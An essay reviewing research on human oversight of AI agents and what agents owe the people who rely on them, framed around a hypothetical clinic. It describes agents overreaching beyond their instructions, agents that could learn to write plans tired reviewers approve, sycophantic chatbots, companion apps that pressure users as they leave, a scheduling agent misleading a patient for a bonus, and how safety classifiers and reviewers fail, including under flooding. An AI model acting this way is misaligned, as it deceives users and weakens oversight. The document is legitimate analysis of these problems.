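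Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, affects even people who are not tired. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent had failed to find the youth price and made an estimate, and only three of the six people noticed. In a second study, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's steps had looked reasonable. Many of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it then did.

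People can also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what it means. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), people did a navigation task with help from an expert system, an early kind of decision software. When the software failed, people who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to the change from doing the task to watching it. For AI agents, the evidence is mostly user reports. One developer studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues spent "quite a bit of time" working out code that an agent had written in order to change something as small as a font size.

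Most of the evidence that people lose skills when they use AI comes from AI systems other than agents. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. This fall is worrying, but the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed too. The software also only marked images and took no actions.

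Mitchell and colleagues' slogan therefore combines a well-supported claim with a more speculative one. People do become less careful during a long session of approvals. It is still uncertain whether months of overseeing agents leave them permanently less able to do so, and this may depend on what the overseeing involves. A nurse gets plenty of practice at triage if she reads every message in full and decides for herself how urgent it is, but none if she just clicks "approve".

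A feedback loop could also create a serious problem for oversight. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people approve.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns results, whereas an agent asks its user to authorise actions, and because agents are changing too quickly for habits to catch up. Anthropic's figures suggest that people are already adapting, but by avoiding permission requests. About 62% of users had bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may just be tired.

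### Two hundred actions an hour

Suppose the clinic's three agents take 200 actions an hour and a nurse needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take 100 minutes for every hour the agents run. The clinic would need two people, one of them doing nothing else. If the nurse tried to keep up alone, she would have 18 seconds per action and no time for patients.

Now suppose that software ranks the actions by risk and she checks only the riskiest tenth. That is 20 actions, which take ten minutes. What she catches depends on two things:

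share of serious errors caught = *r* × *d*

*r* is the share of serious errors that the software places among the 20, and *d* is the share of those that she recognises. If she checks all 200 actions, *r* is 1, but *d* may then be very low. If *d* is 0.15, which is close to the result for Anthropic's testers, and four of the 200 actions are seriously wrong, she will catch 0.6 errors an hour on average.

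With only 20 actions to check, she might recognise 60% of the errors she sees. If the software puts three of the four errors in her pile, she will catch 1.8 an hour, three times as many as before, while reading a tenth as much. If it puts only one there, she will catch 0.6, the same as before, but save 90 minutes. The case for selection therefore depends on her being more attentive when she has less to read. If she could recognise 60% of the errors in all 200 actions, she would catch 2.4 an hour by checking everything, and selection would cause her to miss some of them.

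*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly treats the problem as one of allocating the limited capacity of a reviewer who gets tired. It concludes that sending a person too many cases can make a system less safe. It also warns of flooding, in which an attacker triggers so many requests that a harmful one gets through.

Thirty seconds per check may also be optimistic. Reviewers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study took nearly four minutes to judge each answer. At that speed, 20 checks would take over an hour, though these reviewers were judging the outcome of a whole task rather than a single action.

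A bigger difficulty is that the ranking may be wrong in the same cases as the agent. For example, the triage agent marked the message from the patient whose chest felt "a bit odd" as routine, so any ranking based on its judgement would also put her message near the bottom, and the nurse would be no more likely to see it than before. Selection works well for obviously risky actions, such as deleting a record, but much less well for mistakes that look like ordinary work.

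The nurse could also check ten of the other 180 actions at random, which would take five more minutes. Any one overlooked patient would have only a 1 in 18 chance of being found, but over a 40-hour week the nurse would make 400 of these checks, enough to tell an error rate of one in 50 from one in 500. The clinic would then know whether to trust the ranking, but it would learn this too late to help some of its patients.

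### Improving human review

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to make an agent's work easier to review by changing what people see. In their second study, 12 people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This comparison is only rough because the tasks differed between the summaries.

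The researchers then built an interface around the list and tested it on 12 new people. Each person judged four answers with the new interface and four with the old one, and half of the answers were wrong. People who spotted an error took about 230 seconds on average with the new interface, down from 271 with the old one. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The sample was tiny, but it is not obvious that a design is an improvement if it makes people faster and more confident without helping them find more errors.

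Another approach is to change when people review agents' work. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, which are fixed pauses at steps chosen in advance, from escalation, in which the agent decides to ask for help. A checkpoint would have stopped the clinic's agents before they gave the patient with the odd feeling in her chest a slot in nine days. Escalation would have stopped them only if the triage agent had doubted its own judgement. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred pauses during a task to a single confirmation at the end. That is encouraging, but people can prefer a method that doesn't help them catch more errors. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, also tested 48 people and found that the oversight strategy affected how many problematic actions participants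 were exposed to.

People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of this difference may be because plans contain more to disagree with. People who approve a plan also can't catch mistakes the agent later makes in carrying it out. For example, a manager may approve a sensible plan to move routine follow-ups to next week, but won't see that the agent has confused two patients with the same surname.

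Users could instead write rules in advance for the agent to follow. In an experiment by Yan, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions by approving each action, relying on an automated reviewer, or writing policies about which consequences to allow. The written policies blocked fewer cases of overreach than either of the other methods. Most of the overreaching actions went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

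Making people think before they see the machine's answer has experimental support, but not with agents. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people advice from an AI system on making meals healthier. Participants who had to decide first, wait, or ask to see the advice followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice together with an explanation. They also tended to dislike the designs that helped them most. In the clinic, the nurse could record her own view of a message's urgency before seeing the agent's. This would keep her in practice but save her no time, so it would be practical only for a sample of messages.

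Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotating reviewers between tasks, enforcing breaks and having staff regularly work without AI. They report no trial of rotation with people who oversee agents. Helton and Russell's *Rest is best* (2015) studied a simpler, monotonous watching task and found that a complete rest restored people's attention better than switching to other work did. Moving a tired nurse from approving one agent's actions to approving another's may therefore do little to restore the nurse's attention.

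Another proposal is to test whether these measures work by planting known errors among an agent's actions, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray screening to see whether staff notice them. A reviewer who missed several would take a break or get more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge performance. Staff might then concentrate on finding the planted errors.

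### Can software do the checking?

One reply is that people don't need to review most actions, because software can do it better. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for many users of its coding agent. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system can return to manual approval.

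The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. It stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, and people stopped six that it had allowed. Even if developers are three or four times as careful with their own projects as these testers were, the classifier would still do better than they would on commands like these.

The classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code's auto mode does less well when the danger depends on what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond an agent's instructions, but wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a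 user who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because the classifier did not monitor file edits. Anthropic allows edits inside a project without checking them, reasoning that developers can review them later.

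Anthropic's data from real use also favour the automated check. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These data are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also benefits when people let its agents run for longer. It says that switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews each action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

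Automated review therefore seems good enough to replace approvals that nobody is reading, at least for actions whose danger is visible in the action itself. Many of the clinic's important mistakes would not be visible in this way. A classifier could stop the scheduling agent from deleting the appointment book, but it could not determine whether a patient should wait nine days unless it were better at triage than the triage agent. An agent and a classifier from the same supplier may also miss the same mistakes. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier to reduce the risk that they lead it to a bad decision. Someone at the clinic would still have to check the classifier's work from time to time, but that might take minutes a day.

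### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or have them developed and market them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider either builds the necessary measures into the system or specifies measures for the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

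- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The provider owes most of these duties to the overseer. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

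None of these duties is in force yet. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and emergency patient triage. The later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices. The clinic's triage agent doesn't handle emergencies, but it might still count as a medical device. The letter agent would probably not be high-risk.

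Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind barely address whether an overseer can realistically do what they require at each decision. The objection is fair, and awareness of automation bias is a good example. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study, reviewers only had to decide whether an answer was correct, yet they accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and no limit on how many actions one person may oversee. A nurse who has a stop button and a training certificate but must approve 200 actions an hour might satisfy much of its wording. A provider could test whether she oversees the system "effectively", as Article 14 requires, by planting errors and counting how many she finds.

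## What does an AI agent owe the people who rely on it?

The clinic's nurse and manager can at least look at what the agents do. A patient who books through the scheduling agent sees only the messages it sends her, and a stop button in the manager's office won't help her if they are misleading. She depends on how the agent treats her. Relational integrity is too general to test as it stands. It is easier to test as four duties:

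- to be honest about what the agent is and whom it serves
- to be loyal when the interests of the person relying on it conflict with someone else's
- not to exploit a person's attachment or weakness
- not to damage relations between people

An agent can meet some of these obligations and break others. A companion app, for example, might state on every screen that it is software and still plead with a lonely user not to log off.

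### Friends and services

People may misjudge agents partly because they use the word "trust" for two different things. *AI and Trust* (Schneier, 2025), a published security conference talk, distinguishes interpersonal trust, which is confidence in someone's character, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave reliably and predictably. A friend might take a parcel across town for you out of decency and because they care about your good opinion, while the post office delivers it because laws and technology make delivery dependable. Only social trust can support a service for millions of people.

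Schneier thinks people already mistake companies for friends, and expects AI to make this worse. An AI assistant talks in ordinary language, has intimate information about its user and may be hard to avoid, so it can feel like a friend even though it is a service that a company runs for profit. He calls such services "double agents" because they seem to work for their users but also secretly work for their owners. If a chatbot recommends a hotel, the user can't tell whether it is the best deal or whether the hotel paid the chatbot's owner.

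This is a prediction based on how internet companies make money, and Schneier gives no example of a chatbot whose owner took such a payment. But the hotel case shows why honesty about being a machine is not enough, since the user may know she is talking to software and still not know whose interests it serves.

### Agents for platforms and agents for users

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that what an agent owes the people who rely on it depends largely on who controls it. They describe an intermediary by whether it represents one party or goes between several, whose interests it advances, and how far it determines what the parties can do. A lawyer, for example, should represent one client, while online platforms such as Amazon go between buyers and sellers, advance their own interests and set many of the rules.

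Kapoor and colleagues expect the first successful agents to be "platform agents", which platform companies control and design for their own benefit. These companies already have the users and the data, and they have reason to seek a return on billions in investment. A platform agent could favour its owner's products or those of sellers who share revenue with the owner, and the user would have fewer chances to check because the agent does the shopping. Switching would also be hard, since a new agent would not have spent years learning the user's habits.

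Kapoor and colleagues' alternative is the "agent advocate", which the user controls and which acts only for her. It might run on her device or in an encrypted private cloud. If buyer and seller each had an advocate, neither would have to depend on a go-between with interests of its own. To make this possible, they want public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, common technical standards, and competition rules that stop platforms from shutting advocates out. They also propose credentials that link each agent to a responsible person or company, and clearinghouses that monitor transactions for fraud and collusion.

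They concede that users may prefer the convenience of platform agents, that a company selling advocates may later give in to the same commercial pressures, and that ensuring an agent's loyalty is "far from solved". They reply that agents lie on a spectrum and that society should move as far towards advocates as is safe. That seems reasonable, but user control removes only one source of disloyalty. An agent on the patient's own phone may still flatter her if its developer trained it on users' approval. Advocates could also make waiting lists less fair. If every patient's agent pressed for the earliest appointment, the best agent might get it for someone barely ill.

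### Loyalty in the law of agency

The law dealt with divided loyalty long before AI agents existed. In common-law countries, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, says that agents must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with their role. They may not use their role to profit from a third party, or act for the other side in a deal, unless the principal knows the relevant facts and consents.

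An estate agent who takes a secret payment from a buyer may have to hand it over to the seller, and may lose the commission too, even if the house sold for a fair price. An equally strict rule would be useful for AI agents. If clinics were paying the supplier of a patient's AI booking agent, she could object even if the agent had always served her well.

Schneier's *AI and Trust* (2024) proposes that the company controlling an AI assistant should have a fiduciary responsibility, a legal duty to act in the user's best interest, as some professionals have to their clients.

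Unlike a human agent, software cannot agree to a duty, pay compensation or fear losing its commission, and the *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A person or company therefore has to bear the legal duty.

It is also often unclear who the principal is. The clinic deploys the scheduling agent, so on the ordinary legal view the agent would owe loyalty to the clinic, and the patient would be a third party. An employee of the clinic must not deceive the patient, but does not have to put her interests before the clinic's in every negotiation. Medicine is a special case because doctors have professional duties to their patients, and a clinic should not be able to escape those duties by handing part of the work to software.

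Consent is also harder to rely on with AI agents. A seller can ask an estate agent what a conflict of interest means and hire a different agent. A patient may have "consented" to the scheduling agent's conflicts by accepting terms she never read, and she might turn to the same agent to explain them. A supplier can also change whose interests thousands of AI agents serve in one update, whereas a human agent's character doesn't usually change overnight.

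### What flattery does to people's judgement

An AI system is sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them more than is warranted. This can be a failure of loyalty, because people often ask for advice to find out whether they are wrong.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared how 11 language models and people responded to requests for advice. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than people did. The models also endorsed the writer's conduct 51% of the time in 2,000 online forum disputes where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong.

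The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. On a seven-point scale, people whose chatbot endorsed their behaviour rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than people whose chatbot disapproved, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at up to 2.07 points for feeling in the right and 1.34 for willingness to repair. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after endorsement.

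In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery changed their judgement just as much. Disclosing that a reply comes from an AI is still worthwhile for its own sake, but it doesn't protect people from flattery.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because participants often took neutral replies for approval.

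In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did include a group that used no chatbot, and their results are much more reassuring. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, consulted an ordinary chatbot or consulted one told to flatter more. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chatbot. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations.

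The more flattering chatbot had a weaker moderating effect, but it still left people no further apart than deciding alone did. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict how AI would affect these decisions, and 82% expected it to drive people apart.

Flattering advice can evidently still contain useful information, and the information may matter more than the flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is good evidence against the idea that flattery generally ruins people's decisions. It is much weaker evidence on whether a chatbot should tell an angry patient that she was right to shout at the receptionist. A chatbot can have as much information about an investment problem as the user does, but in a quarrel it gets only one side of the story.

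### Effects on other relationships

The longest of these flattery experiments lasted three weeks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which the user might be acting unwisely, so that flattery could do harm.

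People who used the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one. They scored 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent no less time with other people. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and a statistical analysis linked their lower satisfaction to this narrower gap. The researchers suggest that people may come to judge their friends against a chatbot that understands them without effort.

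Ibrahim and colleagues tested another 1,099 people to see whether flattery instead turns people against whoever they are complaining about. They found no increase in blame towards that person after one conversation, compared with a neutral chatbot. This makes it somewhat more likely that criticism, as well as flattery, contributed to the differences Cheng and colleagues found. The drop in satisfaction is also small, and nobody knows whether it would grow or fade over a year.

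Users are unlikely to solve the problem by choosing better chatbots. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles in a further experiment, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, however, found the extra-flattering version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like moderate flattery, and may like more of it when discussing their own lives than when dividing up money.

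A high satisfaction score does not show that an agent is loyal. Users of Claude gave above-average ratings to conversations with the potential to disempower them. Asking users directly about flattery is a better test. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) did this and found that users rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as far more sycophantic than those designed not to be, with an effect size of 2.32. Without such questions, people may not notice flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

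### Companions and emotional pressure

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support, so their users are especially easy to exploit. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion's reply used emotional pressure, such as trying to make the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

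The researchers also tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it, so they may not be profitable in the long run. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, notes that five of the six apps used them, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

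The 37% figure measures how the apps responded to farewells written by GPT-4o, not how often real users experience that behaviour. In the real chat logs De Freitas and colleagues examined, people said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations, though more often in long ones.

Farewells are a clear case because the user has just said what she wants to do. Attachment by itself is harder to judge. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of a language model to make its replies more or less relationship-seeking. Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday.

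The warmer versions increased people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the colder ones. At first, people also found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth session this advantage had shrunk to 4 points, even as people grew more attached to them. People did not find the warmer versions more helpful, and the month of conversations did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health. Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions, so a developer could not avoid it just by ruling out extreme behaviour. As in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the comparison was with an unusually cold chatbot, which may exaggerate the effect of ordinary warmth.

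Evidence on longer use is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, in turn, lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants completed the second survey. The researchers also did not assign anyone to use a companion, so people whose social lives were already shrinking may have turned to companions for that reason.

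AI companions are not necessarily more addictive than other pastimes. The review of companions as attachment targets describes a 21-day randomized trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion. Forbidding agents to be friendly would be excessive on this evidence. An agent exploits attachment when it uses a person's feelings to get them to do something that they have decided against or that mainly benefits the agent's owner.

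### A request for the earliest appointment

Suppose a patient with a painful shoulder asks the clinic's scheduling agent for the earliest appointment. The doctor is free on Tuesday at nine and on Thursday at two. Thursday afternoons are quiet, and the clinic pays the agent's supplier a bonus for every quiet hour the agent fills. The agent replies, "I can offer you Thursday at two." This is true, but the patient will reasonably conclude that nothing earlier is available.

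| Duty | What it requires of the agent | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Make clear that it is the clinic's software, mention the bonus, and not imply that Thursday is the earliest | Ask whether there is anything earlier and who gains from a Thursday booking |
| Loyalty | Offer Tuesday, with Thursday as an alternative | Send the same requests with and without the bonus and compare the waits |
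| No exploitation | Not use her pain or her fear of missing out to hurry her into accepting | Compare what it offers to anxious, confused and assertive test patients |
| No damage to relations | Not blame the doctor, the receptionist or other patients for the wait | Check its statements about other people against the clinic's records |

The loyalty test would need a few hundred imitation requests and access to the agent's settings. If patients waited 3.1 days on average with the bonus and 2.2 days without it, the bonus would be adding nearly a day to the average wait. The test would not require anyone to work out what the agent was "trying" to do. But patients cannot run it, so the clinic, an auditor or a regulator would have to.

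The clinic might have a good reason to withhold Tuesday's slot, such as keeping it free for emergencies. In that case, the agent's loyalty to this patient would not entitle her to the slot, because the rule protects other patients and might one day protect her. The agent should tell her that Thursday is the earliest appointment for non-urgent cases. A bonus that serves only the clinic's finances does not justify the same delay. The clinic could still fill its quiet hours openly, for example by offering free parking to people who choose Thursday.

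An AI agent acting for the patient could press for an earlier date and would have no reason to accept Thursday for the clinic's sake. But it would know about Tuesday only if the clinic's agent told it the truth, so it would help less than one might expect.

These duties can also conflict. If the receptionist had given Tuesday's slot to a friend, a full explanation might turn the patient against the receptionist. The agent could tell the patient only that the slot is no longer available, and report the matter to the manager. It should not invent a kinder reason, and if the patient asks how to complain, it should explain how.

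### Can software owe anyone anything?

Schneier would reject the idea that an agent owes the patient anything. He argues that AI systems are not people and have no agency of their own, and that a human is always responsible for what they do. On this view, only the companies that build and control agents can have duties, and calling an agent "loyal" encourages people to mistake a service for a friend. A person who owes you honesty can understand a promise and feel ashamed of breaking it, and there is no reason to assume scheduling software can do either.

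Schneier is right that the humans behind an AI agent should answer for its behaviour. But he goes too far when he criticises the EU AI Act for trying to regulate AI systems instead of those humans, because the Act's oversight duties fall on the companies that provide the systems and the organisations that use them.

A machine's behaviour can be held to a standard even though the machine is not a person. A lift must stop level with the floor, and its owner is answerable if it doesn't, though nobody thinks the lift has made a promise. Similarly, saying that the scheduling agent owes the patient honesty can mean that its messages must not mislead her and that some person or company is answerable if they do.

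Applying the standard to the agent's conduct is useful because companies can cause harm without intending it. Cheng and colleagues think that training models to satisfy users has probably made them more sycophantic. An agent could tell a patient she was right to shout at the receptionist without any engineer having decided that it should. A rule against deliberate manipulation might not cover that response, but a test of what the agent says would.

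Several companies may share responsibility for that conduct. The clinic could blame the supplier and the supplier could blame the developer of the underlying model, which would leave the patient with nobody to complain to. The simplest arrangement would be for the clinic to answer to her and then recover any costs from the supplier. The credentials that Kapoor and colleagues propose would help when it is less obvious whose agent someone has been dealing with.

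*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) describes trust in AI as trust between people that the technology mediates. If designers encourage an attachment that leads to deception or manipulation, they fail to show the user honesty and respect, even if they never meet her.

Amugongo and colleagues would also doubt that tests are enough. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others, and argue that an organisation can comply with formal principles without changing who holds power. They want developers to involve communities throughout the life of a system and to record whom they consulted. A clinic that took this advice would ask its patients about the quiet-hours bonus before agreeing it with the supplier, and again after they had used the agent for a few months.

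## Do people trust a system as a whole or part by part?

Suppose the agent that writes the clinic's letters addresses a patient by her sister's name. The patient may decide only to check the clinic's letters, or she may also start to doubt her appointment date and whether anyone has understood her symptoms, even though different agents handled those tasks.

Psychologists call the first reaction component-specific trust, in which people judge each aid on its own record. The second is system-wide trust, in which people judge several aids as one unit, so that one aid's failure lowers trust in the others. Systemic trust, despite the similar name, is trust in the whole system that people can keep while distrusting one part. For example, a patient who distrusts the letter agent may still trust the clinic if she has seen the receptionist correct the agent's mistakes.

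### What each pattern predicts

If one of three separate aids starts to fail, people with component-specific trust will lose trust only in that aid, while people with system-wide trust will lose trust in all three. In the strongest version of system-wide trust, people use a single estimate of reliability for all the aids. If two aids are always right and the third is right 70% of the time, that estimate is 90%, so people trust the good aids too little and the bad one too much. In a clinic, trusting the bad aid too much could be the more dangerous mistake, because it would mean accepting bad triage.

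In a milder version of system-wide trust, people lose the most trust in the aid that failed and somewhat less in the others. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) counts any loss of trust in the other aids as system-wide trust, so even a small drop in trust in one working aid is enough to refute component-specific trust. Reports that system-wide trust is common may therefore mean only that people don't judge each aid entirely separately.

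Letting distrust spread can also be reasonable. Suppose all three of the clinic's agents come from one supplier, and the manager thinks there is a 20% chance that the supplier is careless. An agent from a careful supplier has a 5% chance of a serious fault in its first year, and one from a careless supplier has a 40% chance, so at first each agent's chance of a fault is 12%. If the letter agent then has a serious fault, the chance that the supplier is careless rises to about 67%, and the triage agent's chance of a fault rises to about 28%. If the triage agent came from an unrelated supplier, its chance would stay at 12%.

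Some aids also depend on one another. The scheduling agent uses the triage agent's urgency ratings, so anyone who learns that the ratings are wrong should doubt the schedule too. In an example from Lopez and colleagues, a processing plant is safe only when every subsystem works, so operators should stop using all of them once one becomes unreliable.

### Experiments with two, four and eight gauges

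Early experiments suggested that people trust a system part by part. Lopez and colleagues describe studies by Lee and Moray from the early 1990s, in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control its three subsystems by hand or leave them to automation. One subsystem sometimes failed, and people's trust in it could change without affecting their trust in the other two.

*Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009) suggests instead that people trust a system as a whole. Its 36 participants did a tracking task that imitated flying a drone while they watched two gauges, each with its own automated aid. The aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition, according to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016). Participants seemed to combine their experience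 of both aids into one overall estimate of reliability. This may not happen in other systems, because a poor aid made up half of this one and people who are busy steering have little attention left for telling two aids apart.

Rice and Geels dealt with both problems in a later experiment, which Rice and colleagues summarise. It had four gauges, three of them with perfect aids, and no steering task, and the results were similar. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, also used four gauges, with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Giving people information and feedback about the aids improved their overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern. Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, report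 that even accurate, detailed information about each aid's reliability did not remove the effect in Rice and Geels's experiment. Publishing each agent's error rate might therefore help the clinic's staff work better, but they might still not treat the agents separately.

*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2013) compared two kinds of error in an experiment with eight gauges, where one aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. The faulty aid gave false alarms for some participants and missed real failures for others. The researchers measured compliance, which is acting when an aid raises an alarm, and reliance, which is carrying on when it stays silent. Both kinds of error made people depend less on the seven perfect aids, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance more than misses did.

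This may be because people notice a false alarm immediately but may not notice a miss. If the same is true in the clinic, a triage agent that marks too many harmless messages as urgent would damage trust in the other agents more than one that overlooks sick patients, even though overlooking them is worse.

The participants in these experiments came from one university and had little practice with the aids. People who know their equipment may be better at judging each part separately. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes 13 experienced fighter pilots who monitored four drones at a time in a realistic cockpit simulator. In four of the six scenarios, one drone made errors. The pilots did not significantly lose trust in the reliable drones. Giving the drones different names and apparent abilities made no clear difference.

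The study had only 13 pilots, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and its lead researcher, Joseph Lyons, told Dolan that others needed to replicate it. But Lopez and colleagues note that only three earlier studies had run over several days, and these were among the few to find component-specific trust. This suggests that people may trust a system as a whole partly because they are new to it. If so, the clinic's nurse may learn to judge each agent separately, but a patient who deals with them twice a year probably won't.

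### Distrust that spreads to people

Patients are more like airline passengers than pilots, because they depend on equipment they know almost nothing about. Winter and colleagues asked 98 Europeans to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot announced that the automation had failed but there was no emergency. People who imagined this version trusted the masks less than a comparison group did, and in most cases their trust in the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and video screens was lower by nearly as much.

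Rice and colleagues repeated the test with 94 Americans, then had another 120 imagine a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light. Distrust spread to other devices both times. The researchers examined about a dozen traits, including age, income and knowledge of automation, but only a general tendency to feel negative when automation fails predicted who would lose trust in the working devices. That tendency explained about a fifth of the variation.

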